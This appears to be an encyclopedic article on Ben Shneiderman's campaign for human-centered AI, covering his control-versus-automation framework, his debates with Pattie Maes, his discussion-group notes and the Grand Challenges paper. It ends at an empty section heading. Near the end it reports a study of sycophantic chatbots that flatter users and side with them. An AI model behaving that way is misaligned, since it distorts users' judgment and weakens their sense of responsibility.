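# Ben Shneiderman's advocacy and community building for human-centered AI

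## The case for human-centered AI in Shneiderman's talks and debates

Ben Shneiderman is an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Maryland and a pioneer of human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. He founded Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory in 1983 and directed it until 2000. In 1982 he coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which users act step by step on visible objects, get quick feedback and can reverse their actions, such as dragging a file to a trash can on the screen.

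Since about 2019 Shneiderman has campaigned for human-centered AI (HCAI), which means designing AI to amplify people's abilities and keep them in control. The term also refers to the movement for this approach. In the abstract of *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 Imperial College London lecture, Shneiderman contrasted HCAI with earlier research that emphasized the autonomy, correctness and efficiency of machines. HCAI developers are supposed to measure how well people perform with a system and how satisfied they are. Most of the talks in the campaign center on a single diagram.

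### One scale or two

Engineers have long described automation on a single scale. The best-known is the ten-level list that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The Society of Automotive Engineers uses a similar scale for cars, from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (full autonomy). On such a scale, every step toward automation is by definition a step away from human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the draft of the paper behind the campaign, Shneiderman called this trade-off unnecessary and admitted that many textbooks had repeated it, "including my own".

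Shneiderman instead proposes a two-dimensional framework that treats human control and computer automation as separate scales, so a design can be high on both. The two scales form four quadrants, and the draft illustrates each with the same medical device, the pump that delivers pain medicine.

| Human control | Automation | Everyday examples | Pain-relief design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mousetrap, landmine | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
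| Low | High | Airbag, pacemaker | A machine picks the dose from the time of day, activity and body sensors |
| High | Low | Bicycle, piano | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lockout of 6–10 minutes prevents overdoses |
| High | High | Elevator, digital camera | The patient squeezes a trigger, software adapts the dose to patient and disease, and a hospital control center monitors hundreds of pumps |

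Shneiderman does not want every product in the last row. An airbag has to fire before anyone can react, and people play the piano partly for the pleasure of getting better at it. The edges of the chart also mark two dangers, excessive automation and excessive human control. Shneiderman's standard case of the first is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing left out of the user manual. For the second, the draft's example is drunk driving, which a breathalyzer lock on the ignition would prevent. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, keeps both dangers but calls them over-automation and over-control.

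In talk after talk, Shneiderman uses the digital camera to show that a system can combine high automation with high human control. A phone camera's software sets the aperture and focus, compensates for shaking hands and copes with difficult light. The user points the phone, zooms, picks a mode such as portrait or panorama, and decides when to take the picture. The user can also force the flash on or off, and can crop or brighten the picture later. The screen shows a live preview of the picture. If the autofocus locks onto a nearby bush instead of the person behind it, a user who knows how can tap the person to refocus.

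The camera example answers the single-scale view because the automated steps are mostly ones the user didn't want to perform, and the user can reverse several of them. Someone who sets aperture and focus by hand makes more decisions, but most people want to control the picture itself, and the software helps them get the one they had in mind. That control comes mostly from being able to preview the picture, override the automatic settings and easily try again.

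The argument has a weakness, though, because the old scale still applies to any one subtask. At a given moment, either the software sets the focus or the user does. The camera scores high on both scales only if automation is measured by the steps and control by the result. That is a sensible choice, but Shneiderman's draft lists objective measures of control and autonomy as research still to do, so for now placing a product on the chart is a matter of judgment. For example, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, classifies an "intelligent teammate" that keeps interrupting a writer as *low* automation, which is far from obvious.

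Shneiderman has also used the digital photography example inconsistently. After a talk in Washington in June 2024, an online viewer asked about people setting goals while AI handles the details. According to the minutes, PSW Science's *Human-Centered AI* (2024), Shneiderman rejected the idea and cited digital photography, where the human handles the details and can always override the AI's choices. In the 2020 draft, however, the point of the example is that the camera handles quite a few details. The part about overriding holds up better, and the secretary may have compressed the answer in the minutes.

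### How the standard talk is built

An early version appears in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the slides for a talk at Stanford on October 30, 2019. Shneiderman began with Maryland's inventions, then contrasted rationalism, which he assigned to AI, with empiricism, which he assigned to HCI. He next listed AI design principles to change, including humanoid robots, hidden features and missing audit trails. After that he showed the chart, empty at first, and filled it in slide by slide with an airbag, a bicycle and a piano, today's cars and self-driving cars, and a hoped-for "trusted, reliable and safe" car in the upper right. He added the camera and the elevator to the same corner at the end.

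In December 2019 Shneiderman gave a talk on the same theme to the Coalition for Networked Information, a group concerned with libraries and digital scholarship. Cohen (2019), who was in the audience, described the talk in *Automation and Agency*. He was struck by the chart and by a camera app that improves night photos while leaving composition and timing to the user. Cohen was easy to win over, since he had started his newsletter to look for technology of this kind.

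By 2021 the talk had settled into three parts, which the abstract in SIGCHI's *Human-Centered AI* (2021) lists as the framework, design metaphors and governance structures. Shneiderman uses the metaphors to try to change what designers picture when they think of AI. The main one is the supertool, an AI-based tool that lets people do what they could not do alone, without being made to seem like a person. *Human-Centered AI* (2021), the slides for a June 2021 talk to BayCHI, a San Francisco Bay Area HCI group, gives camera controls, route choices in navigation apps, spelling correction and the Bloomberg Terminal as examples of supertools. The slides also include "active appliances" such as dishwashers, "tele-bots" such as the da Vinci surgical system, which a surgeon steers from a console, and control centers for hospitals.

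Shneiderman proposes design metaphors for AI to replace existing ones. HFES's *Book Review*, an assessment of his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, lists the pairs: supertools instead of intelligent agents, tele-bots instead of teammates, and control centers instead of assured autonomy. An agent here is software that is given a goal and takes actions on the user's behalf. In the teammate metaphor, people and AI work as members of one team. Shneiderman objects to both the agent and teammate metaphors partly on moral grounds. In *Human-Centered AI* (2021), the slides for an October 2021 lecture in Vienna, he wrote that only humans are liable, legally and morally. He also objects on design grounds, because computers have huge databases and superhuman sensors that designers who model AI on a human colleague may fail to exploit.

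Shneiderman pressed this point harder at some times than at others. In the abstract for *Human Centered AI* (2021), a tutorial at Maryland that May, he promised metaphors that "combine" the idea of autonomous teammates with supertools. The abstract for his BayCHI talk twelve days later does not mention teammates. He had already said flatly in the 2020 draft that computers are not teammates, so the tutorial wording looks more like diplomacy than a change of mind.

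The governance part covered audit trails (a "flight data recorder for every robot"), safety culture inside companies, and independent oversight by people outside the organization that built a system. Shneiderman developed these proposals at greater length in policy papers.

Shneiderman spoke mostly to people who design or study interfaces. His web page *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists recordings of an hour-long lecture at Imperial College London in February 2021, a three-hour tutorial at the ACM Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI) that April, and the 95-minute BayCHI meeting. The Dyson School of Design Engineering broadcast the Imperial lecture, according to the Institute for Systems Research's *Ben Shneiderman video talk on human-centered AI now available*. The Vienna lecture was an online event moderated by the political scientist Allison Stanger, and its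 abstract in TU Wien's *Human-Centered AI* (2021) also addressed educators, product managers and government agency staff. BayCHI had announced the AI researcher Peter Norvig as respondent, so Shneiderman could expect more challenge there.

PSW Science, a Washington society with a general membership, recorded a small audience for Shneiderman's 2024 talk: 79 people in the room, 27 on the live stream, and 246 views of the video in its first two weeks. Slides, abstracts and head counts show what he argued and to whom, but not whether any listener went on to design anything differently.

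### The New York Times profile

The argument reached a much larger audience on May 22, 2020, when the New York Times ran a profile of Shneiderman by the technology reporter John Markoff on the front page of its Business section. In the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Markoff described Shneiderman as being on a "crusade" to convince the AI world that it is heading the wrong way. That February, Shneiderman had gone to a conference in Phoenix on "Assured Autonomy" and told the organizers that even their title was wrong. "I've come to see that names and metaphors are very important," he told Markoff.

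Markoff also asked other researchers for their views. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, considered the framework imperfect but knew of nothing better. Missy Cummings, who then ran Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, denied that the two-dimensional model was a fresh perspective. She argued that how far people and machines collaborate should depend on how uncertain the system is and how critical the outcome is. Nuclear reactors, for example, are highly automated because people often cannot react fast enough to push the control rods in.

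The reactor is a weak counterexample, since Shneiderman exempts tasks that need rapid action, and Markoff's article lists control rods among the exceptions. Cummings's general point is stronger, because Shneiderman's chart shows the positions a design can take, and uncertainty and criticality help to decide which one it should take. Shneiderman's draft does say that well-understood tasks suit high automation with little human control and that poorly understood tasks need both automation and human control, so the disagreement is narrower than it appeared in the newspaper. As for novelty, the draft itself cites critics who had been refining or attacking the ten levels for two decades.

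Shneiderman praised Markoff's New York Times profile but disliked how it portrayed him. "Markoff portrays me as a critic of AI," Shneiderman said in *Shneiderman's human-computer interaction advocacy profiled in The New York Times* (2020), a news item from Maryland's Institute for Systems Research, "but I'm really an advocate of HCI and visualization." Shneiderman preferred to offer "positive positions". The distinction mattered because people who build AI are more likely to listen to a colleague with a design method than to an opponent. But Markoff's portrayal had some basis. A few months later, in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman called it dangerous for humanity to start design from machine autonomy, and linked that approach to stock market flash crashes and fatal accidents with self-driving cars.

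### The 1997 debates with Pattie Maes

The dispute over control predates Shneiderman's campaign for human-centered AI. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory twice, at the IUI conference in January and at CHI, the main HCI conference, in March. CHI 97 (1997) billed the second debate as direct manipulation against intelligent software agents, with Jim Miller of Apple as referee. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) published excerpts in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

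Shneiderman based his side of the debate on what people can see. One demonstration plotted about 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many cases ran well over. The plot also showed odd lines of dots, which the team first took for a bug. They turned out to be drug arrests, all from one county and one day. Shneiderman argued that nobody would have programmed an agent to look for that pattern, while the eye picks it up in a tenth of a second.

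The other half of Shneiderman's case was that users will take responsibility for what they do with a system if they can understand and predict it. He argued that presenting a program as a person misleads its designers, deceives its users and takes away users' sense of having done the job themselves. Unpredictability also causes practical problems, because operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automation they do not understand, even when it could have helped them. Shneiderman ended by asking both camps to provide evidence by reporting on "real users doing real tasks".

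Maes defined a software agent as software that knows the user's habits and interests, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. She gave three reasons why people would need agents. The World Wide Web was too large, unstructured and changeable to lay out on a screen. The new users were ordinary consumers who could not program their video recorders. And the number of things people had to keep track of kept growing, so eventually they would have to delegate. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. An owner could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and hold the price until the two months allowed for the sale were nearly over.

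Maes used the example of a car engine to answer the argument that a good interface makes agents unnecessary. Even if the engine had a perfect interface for repairs, she still would not want to repair it herself. Delegating would leave her ignorant about engines, which she accepted because she preferred to learn other things. She would also lose some control over details, which was fine as long as the job got done. But she said users had to understand what the agent did and be able to take over, and she limited her own work to tasks where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, did little harm. She agreed that people should be responsible for what their agents do, but thought agents raised no problem of responsibility that other software did not.

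By the end, the two were closer than the debate's billing suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, and thought they disagreed mainly because Shneiderman worked on well-organized data for professionals while she worked on messy data for everyone else. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", agreeing that adaptive software could be useful "below the table", as in a car engine, as long as the controls above it stayed predictable. He later drew a sharper contrast in the policy essay, where he presented Maes as the advocate of "machine autonomy", although she had said in 1997 that she preferred not to call her programs autonomous agents.

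Shneiderman counted natural-language interaction among the field's failures and doubted that speech would ever be generally usable, but typing requests in plain language is now the normal way to use ChatGPT and its competitors. Maes was right that people would delegate, but her restriction to tasks where mistakes do little harm has not lasted.

In the debate at CHI, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was taking pictures with it as they spoke, and most came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman concluded that agents do not always do what people expect, and divided the blame among Wexelblat, the manufacturer and himself, since he had not explained the camera. In his later campaign, cameras became an example of high control, but by then their interfaces had gained a live preview and a focus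 point that the user can tap.

Maes and Shneiderman were due to debate again on November 4, 2026, in a 90-minute keynote at UIST, a user interface technology conference in Detroit, with Cliff Lampe of the University of Michigan as moderator. UIST's announcement, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), describes the first round as having no winner. Direct manipulation became the basis of touch screens and creative tools, and Maes's agents arrived under other names, such as recommender systems and copilots. The speakers were to revisit their arguments and discuss how to balance delegation with human control in current AI. On November 24 the conference's page still carried only the announcement.

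### The blank prompt and the long-running agent

Shneiderman presented a current version of the case in a keynote on March 23, 2026, at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for information. The abstract in CHIIR (2026) calls generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed" and recommends search tools with compact control panels. A week later, he described the talk in the *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), one of a series of numbered posts to an email discussion group.

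Shneiderman criticized the empty text box that chatbots give users for typing requests. He wrote that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, but most users do not know about them and so never ask for them. An old rule in HCI is that people recognize options more easily than they recall them. He therefore proposed keeping the typed request and adding a control panel beside it, where users could choose goals, styles, tones and formats. They would refine the result by editing the text or choosing from further panels suited to the task. AI would still set defaults and make recommendations, but nothing on the screen would suggest a humanlike agent.

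Shneiderman expected users of such an interface to take on more ambitious tasks. By the standard he set in 1997, this prediction needs a study with real users. Chirag Shah, an information researcher who had corresponded with Shneiderman about the talk, suggested a similar test, a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt. Shah agreed with much of the argument but thought "just a tool" was too weak a description of AI because AI, unlike a hammer, can change what its users believe they know.

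In the keynote, Shneiderman presented the opposing case by quoting a 2024 article by Ryen White, a search researcher. White argued that natural language is a powerful way to express intentions and that specialized agents can take over breaking a large task into parts. In a message to Shneiderman after the conference, White shared the aim of keeping people in control and found the question especially interesting now that AI can "tackle long-running, complex tasks" and there are new ways to coordinate agents.

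White made this point politely, but it is a serious difficulty for the camera example. Tapping the right face works because the user is looking at the screen. A photographer also sees the result before committing to it and can retake a bad shot in a second. An agent that works for hours makes many decisions while nobody is watching. No preview can show where those decisions will lead, and some, such as sending a message or making a payment, may be hard to undo.

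In his 2020 draft, Shneiderman had already identified two difficulties that he left open: people lose the skills they need when automation fails, and they struggle to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act. Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, puts both at the center of the debate about agents. Passi argues that current agent designs hinder oversight and that extended use of AI erodes the abilities oversight requires. This is a position paper that builds on older automation research. If Passi is right, a manual override will not be enough, because the person using it will be out of practice.

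So the camera example does not carry over well to agents, but the two-dimensional framework might with other examples. A dishwasher runs unattended once the user picks a program, and the user can stop it to add a plate, but it can do far fewer things than an agent can. The control center for pain pumps is a closer match, since its staff supervise hundreds of devices and review the audit trails. Maes's Kasbah may be the closest. It could work alone for two months because its owner had set a lowest price and a deadline. In these cases people exercise control by setting limits beforehand, interrupting when necessary and checking the record afterward. The panel Shneiderman proposed for ChatGPT offers goals, styles, tones and formats. For an agent that works overnight, it would also need settings for how much the agent may spend, which files it may change, and when it must stop and ask.

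## The Human-Centered AI discussion group and its notes

Shneiderman wrote up the 2026 search keynote for the Human-Centered AI Google Group, an email list that began in March 2021 as messages to a few dozen colleagues. By spring 2023, the list had more than 3,000 subscribers, and Shneiderman had sent out 100 numbered notes totaling about 120,000 words.

These figures come from Shneiderman's history of the group, which fills the 100th and 101st notes. The HCI International conference reprinted the 100th in a 2023 circular, *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"*, and added an advance copy of the 101st. The group's website has a searchable archive of the notes, so readers can check his account of their contents. Shneiderman is the only source for the number of subscribers and replies, and for how the replies affected a draft.

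At first, members of the list also helped Shneiderman expand three journal articles into the book *Human-Centered AI* by commenting on the ideas, suggesting references and offering examples. After the book came out in early 2022, Shneiderman kept writing the notes because they were a reason to read papers and practice writing for wider audiences. The book also brought in readers for the notes. On a web page from April 2022, Shneiderman put an invitation to join the group directly under the book's introduction.

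The pace of the notes has varied a good deal. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* cites the 19th note and dates it to September 12, 2021, so the early notes came about every ten days. From then until the 101st, due on May 3, 2023, Shneiderman kept almost exactly to one a week. The first hundred averaged one every eight days. The 155th went out on March 30, 2026, so the latest 54 took nearly three years, or about 20 days each. HCI International's *Successful conclusion of HCII 2026* (2026), which invited people to join that summer, described the notes as "occasional posts" and gave no newer subscriber count. Workload may explain the slowdown, since Shneiderman wrote in 2023 that the weekly notes were taking more and more effort.

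### How a note is made

Shneiderman starts with a draft, which may be an essay, a set of guidelines or a comment on someone's new paper. The 155th note, which a subscriber forwarded and put online, has a typical mix. Shneiderman opened with the keynote, then quoted messages from two researchers, one of whom disagreed with part of the argument. He finished with "Other Items", including a National Science Foundation funding program and a report on chatbot harms. Other notes, such as the 85th on the Grand Challenges paper, carried announcements.

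Each weekly note drew 5 to 20 replies. Some pointed to new papers or events, and others disagreed with the draft. Shneiderman summarized the "thoughtful respectful differences of opinions" and sent each summary to the commenter, who could edit, refine or withdraw it. He then included the summaries in the next note. He politely declined requests to post job notices, explaining that the group was for ideas.

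Three volunteers took over some of the other work. Torrey Mortenson ran a Slack group for further discussion, Mengnan Du kept a list of research centers, courses and events, and Chenhao Tan handled requests to join.

Shneiderman lets commenters correct his summaries of their views before he sends them out, which few email lists do. This keeps hasty replies from reaching 3,000 strangers and gives commenters little cause to complain of being misquoted. But he also chooses which objections to his own views the list will see, and other subscribers cannot know what he left out. By 2023 the group worked mainly as a newsletter with a good letters section, because most subscribers did not take part. Even 20 replies from a list of 3,000 is less than 1%.

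An open forum can preserve replies that an editor summarizing a debate between two positions can easily lose. In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) asked a technical group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society whether AI agents should count as tools or teammates. Within five days, at least seven researchers had answered, at whatever length they liked, and two rejected the choice. Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University thought the labels mattered less than whether people have an accurate idea of what an agent can do. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University wanted designers to start from the joint activity of people and machines.

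### Three drafts that reached print

Shneiderman used the list to test drafts of articles before publishing them. One was a set of guidelines for journalists and editors on reporting about robots, AI and computers. It appeared in the 60th note, around June 2022 judging by the notes before and after it. The discussion led to revised versions in the 61st and 62nd notes, and Shneiderman then published the guidelines on the blogging platform Medium. They encourage reporters to emphasize that computers are different from people and to make clear that people are responsible for how technology gets used.

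That September, two Princeton computer scientists published a longer list, *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), based on more than 50 articles from five news outlets. The first pitfall is attributing agency to AI, as in a New York Times sentence about AI "starting to take over" repetitive tasks in classrooms. Another is illustrating stories about software with pictures of humanoid robots. The last is calling AI an inscrutable black box, which Kapoor and Narayanan think lets developers escape responsibility. These three pitfalls are close to Shneiderman's concerns. Others, such as reusing a company's publicity terms or printing "90% accuracy" without saying how it was measured, have more to do with ordinary reporting standards.

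In the blog post that introduced the checklist, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan named several people whose earlier efforts against hype had inspired them, including Shneiderman and, listed first, the linguist Emily Bender. The checklist itself cites Bender on particular pitfalls but never cites Shneiderman. So the guidelines had some influence on other critics of AI reporting, though probably less than Bender's work did. Neither document shows whether any newsroom adopted the guidelines.

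The second draft, on "granularity of control", went out as the 26th note. It dealt with a weak spot in the two-dimensional framework, which is that for any single subtask either the person or the software is in charge. Shneiderman's solution was to stop rating whole products and to go through their tasks one at a time. The National Academy of Engineering published a much-changed version in April 2022, as a guest contribution that did not necessarily reflect the Academy's views. There Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, split driving into five sample tasks:

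| Driving task | Who should control it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the route | Mostly the driver, with software showing the options |
| Responding to emergency vehicles | The driver entirely, who may have to follow hand signals from police |
| Parking | Largely the software |
| Setting the speed | The driver, who may use cruise control to hold it |
| Staying in lane | The software, in some circumstances |

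One of the essay's four types of control, "degree of control," replaces the old levels of automation, on the grounds that a programmable thermostat gives homeowners more control over the temperature, not less. "Shared control" is the division of labor in the digital camera. "Evolution of control" covers devices that become more automated as they improve, as automatic transmissions did over several decades, so the table above will go out of date.

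"Time frames of control" is the most useful of the four for AI agents that work for hours on their own. A machine can have control from moment to moment while people keep it over longer periods. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles, but controllers on the ground choose where to explore and deal with equipment failures. An airliner has at least four layers of control: automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans by the hour, and managers use recorded engine data to plan maintenance by the week. This is a better model for an overnight agent than the camera is, but it still depends on the people in the slower layers finding out about problems in time. A rover in trouble can often stop and wait for instructions, but an agent may have already sent a wrong payment by the time anyone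 notices.

Shneiderman left open whether a car should refuse to go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit, which would save many lives but would also hold up a parent racing to the hospital with an injured child. To help decide how much oversight AI systems need in such hard cases, he sorted them in the 77th note by level of harm and speed of operation. This partly answers Missy Cummings's objection, in the New York Times profile, that the right amount of automation depends on how critical the outcome is.

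The third draft changed the most. Shneiderman sent it to the group as the 40th note under the title "Are there gendered ways to AI?", printed the feedback in the 41st, and rewrote it around a contrast between "blue-sky" visionaries and "muddy-boots" pragmatists. Scientific American published it in September 2022, after six months of editing, as *Artificial Intelligence Needs Both Pragmatists and Blue-Sky Visionaries*. The visionaries include the founders of AI and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whom Shneiderman faulted for celebrating AI as inevitable. The pragmatists deal with biased and faulty systems, and most of Shneiderman's examples are women, such as Cathy O'Neil, who wrote about harmful scoring algorithms, and Cynthia Rudin, who builds models that people can interpret. The published article addresses the original question only in a remark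 that many of the pragmatists are women and in a closing paragraph on the camp's diversity.

The group's contribution to these results is hard to separate from the editors'. Shneiderman says that discussion on the list produced new versions of the guidelines, but he credits the Academy's editing process with the extensive revision of the control essay.

### Teammate, tool or something else

After two years of notes, Shneiderman had found that "established beliefs were hard to change". One of his own beliefs had changed a little, and he now sought safer systems instead of promising safe ones. Neither he nor those who disagreed with him changed their views much about what to call AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* traces this dispute to two computing pioneers of the 1960s, J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped for a partnership of people and machines, and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted instruments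 to extend the human intellect. It calls Shneiderman the most vocal modern proponent of Engelbart's view.

In mid-2022 Shneiderman debated the point by email with Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, and summarized the exchange in the 65th note. Shneiderman argued that because people and computers are so different, the supertool metaphor is more likely to lead designers to use computers' distinctive strengths. Endsley agreed that the AI of the day had no "teammate"-like qualities, but asked whether teaming with AI might become possible or desirable later, and what capabilities it would take. This was a few months before ChatGPT was released. Agents can now plan and carry out long tasks, so there is much less doubt that teaming is possible, and most of the argument is about whether it is desirable.

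Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University made a fuller case for the teammate metaphor in McCarthy's thread. Researchers define a team as members who depend on one another and pursue a common goal in different roles. The members need not be alike and can include animals, such as search-and-rescue dogs. Cooke would treat machine teammates as another species. In her view, calling a machine a teammate does not put it in charge or make it humanlike, and designers can draw on existing research about how teams form, work and train.

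The dog comparison also helps answer Shneiderman's moral objection that only people are liable, since a rescue dog's handler is responsible for the dog. But Shneiderman's case rests on what a word makes designers picture, and most people who hear "teammate" think of a colleague. The argument would work outside the research community only if people there also learned Cooke's definition. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick" instead, arguing that the two-sided debate hides things practitioners need.

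Shneiderman also exchanged emails with the HCI researcher Michael Muller about describing AI in human terms, and the discussion ran on Medium as *On AI Anthropomorphism*. The 2023 history praises it as a good example of vigorous but respectful debate, without giving Muller's reasons. Shneiderman took the same position as in the journalists' guidelines. In the human factors forum, Christopher Miller, chief scientist at the research company Smart Information Flow Technologies, offered an opposing argument. He said people regularly treat complex machines as social partners whatever experts call them, so researchers should study when this happens and perhaps design for it. Stephanie Tulk Jesso of Binghamton University saw this habit as a hazard, because merely giving a self-driving car a human name and voice can make people trust it more, whatever its real abilities. She also worried that humanlike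 agents might make it easier for people to treat their human teammates worse.

Chirag Shah's disagreement in 2026 was different, because Shah mostly shared Shneiderman's view. A few months earlier, Shah and Lynda Tamine had argued that the phrase "human-AI collaboration" misrepresents what happens when people search for information and obscures who is accountable. Shneiderman wrote to Shah that people have goals, intentions and desires, while any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed with this description of AI but thought it might understate the practical stakes. In Shah's view, AI systems can change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and blur who deserves credit for an idea. Shah wrote that the systems have these effects "precisely because they are deployed as if" they had agency.

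Shah then said that "supertool" captured the point well, which seems generous, because the word suggests more power but doesn't convey that a tool can affect its user's judgment. Rayo had raised the same problem in 2023, when he called the tool label dangerous because it masks what these technologies do to people's thinking. The 155th note also includes evidence for Shah's position. In it, Shneiderman reported a study in Science by Myra Cheng and colleagues on sycophantic AI, which flatters its users and takes their side. People who got such answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair a relationship, and they rated the answers as higher in quality. Shneiderman was most interested in the finding that users became less willing to accept responsibility. Since 1997 he had argued that people take responsibility for what they do with tools they understand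 and can predict, but a flattering chatbot can be predictable and still undermine that responsibility.

### ChatGPT and artificial general intelligence

Shneiderman first discussed OpenAI's language models in the 56th note, on GPT-3, and turned to ChatGPT in the 83rd. He found ChatGPT impressive as a supertool but wanted guardrails, oversight and regulation against fabricated answers and abusive language. When others called for a pause, he sided with those who wanted to "pause dissemination, while continuing development". This was nearly the reverse of the best-known proposal of spring 2023, a Future of Life Institute open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Shneiderman's position fits a designer's view that the harm comes from releasing a product before it has proper controls, but it would do little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory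 before release.

Neither pause happened. By the 155th note, Shneiderman had moved from discussing whether people should have ChatGPT to proposing a better interface for it. This reflected the same belief as the 2023 history, that improved interfaces would help users get what they wanted.

Shneiderman has been more skeptical of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. In the 92nd note, he praised a paper called *How AI Fails Us*, which dismisses AGI as "poorly defined" and criticizes "actually existing AI" for its emphasis on competing with humans, on autonomy and on centralization. The paper presents collaborative projects such as Wikipedia, citizen science and open-source software as an alternative. The 93rd note included comments from several subscribers. The paper's objection is mainly about which technology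 is worth building, so rapid progress in AI does not refute it. But that progress does make the vagueness of "AGI" a weaker reason to set the subject aside, because a system can be dangerous without meeting anyone's definition.

Shneiderman gave that danger more attention in 2026. At the HCI International conference in Montreal that July, he introduced the keynote speaker, Yoshua Bengio, one of the visionaries from the Scientific American essay. Bengio now warned of imminent dangers and said that safeguards were improving but could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities. In a summary written for both HCI International and the Google Group, Shneiderman called the talk "powerful and thought-provoking". He endorsed Bengio's goals of preventing intolerable harm, sharing power and spreading the benefits of AI evenly, but expected them to be hard to reach while current leaders made decisions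 for profit.

Bengio's own project, Scientist AI, is a design for a "disinterested" predictor that puts honesty ahead of pleasing the user. It is closer to a supertool than to a teammate, and it addresses the flattery problem directly. The group had started out discussing cameras and navigation apps, but Shneiderman now planned to follow the summary with a description of the 160-page *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

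## Joint work with conferences, professional societies and policy bodies

The HCI International conference ran special sessions of invited talks on human-centered AI in 2021 and 2022. In 2022 it also made Shneiderman the first recipient of its medal for societal impact. Bengio received the medal in 2026, when Shneiderman introduced him at the conference. Constantine Stephanidis, who chairs the conference, wrote a foreword to Shneiderman's history of the discussion group and described the sessions as a contribution to "Ben's efforts".

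Shneiderman has also worked with the main professional society for computing and with the US National Academies, mostly on safety and oversight. The resulting documents carry more authority than a note to an email list, but they also contain more compromise because other people had to agree to them.

### Twenty-six authors and six challenges

The HCI International sessions led to *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, 2023), a 47-page research agenda with 26 authors, including Shneiderman. According to HCI International's announcement, *Open Access White Paper* (2023), Shneiderman started the process, Ozlem Garibay and Brent Winslow led the work, and the conference sponsored the meetings and the open-access publication. The announcement calls the paper "exceptionally broad and deep", but this is not really an outside opinion,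 since Stephanidis and the conference's founder, Gavriel Salvendy, are both co-authors.

The group formed in early 2021. Its members were volunteers from universities, industry and government in North America, Europe and Asia, whom the organizers found through professional networks. They first answered an online questionnaire about the obstacles to HCAI, the scientific opportunities and the research they would recommend. Then they sorted the answers into a concept map, a diagram that groups related ideas, and ranked the main areas in another online questionnaire. They presented the results in an open session on July 26, 2021. In a closed online meeting the next day, they cut the list to six challenges, which members then wrote up. A workshop on priorities followed at the 2022 conference, and the paper appeared on January 2, 2023.

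| Challenge: AI should... | One of the open research questions |
|---|---|
| Serve human well-being | Can software identify social media bots accurately, and what would a ban on them do? |
| Be responsibly designed | How far can an algorithm correct for biased training data? |
| Respect privacy | Can people effectively withdraw consent to the use of their data? |
| Follow human-centered design and evaluation | How can testers measure a system whose performance keeps changing? |
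| Be subject to governance and oversight | What is the best way to certify responsible design? |
| Respect human cognitive capacities | Can AI be a true teammate, or only a "super tool"? |

Ozmen Garibay and colleagues treat well-being as the overall purpose, responsible design and privacy as principles, design and governance as processes, and good interaction between people and AI as the product. They call the list the consensus of 26 experts. But the organizers recruited people already interested in HCAI, so the consensus is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general would have picked.

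The paper ends with about 50 recommendations, each marked for researchers, developers, business leaders or policy makers. Some, such as "Be inclusive" and "Avoid bias", which apply to all four groups, are too broad to check. The governance chapter is more concrete. It calls for independent certification of AI products, perhaps with labels like those on food, and for records of objections that developers decided not to accommodate. It also says that no company should "mark its own homework", and cites a 2016 proposal by Shneiderman for ways to prevent that.

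The co-authors were less receptive to Shneiderman's other ideas. The introduction endorses the two-dimensional framework, and one recommendation is to combine human control with a high level of automation. But the chapter on interaction includes a table, adapted from another researcher, in which human control falls from "absolute" to "none" as AI takes over interpreting a situation, deciding and acting. Shneiderman has argued against this single scale for years. The paper also recommends more research on human-AI teaming and leaves open whether AI should be a teammate or a supertool. It is therefore a product of the whole group, and better evidence of interest in HCAI as a broad topic than of agreement with Shneiderman's version of it. HCI International hasn't taken sides either, and in 2026 it held a satellite event on "Human-AI Teaming" for the second year running.

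The recommendations are addressed to types of people rather than to named institutions that had agreed to carry them out. HCI International suggested that the paper could serve as the basis for a semester-long university course, without reporting that any course had used it.

### A safety board for algorithms

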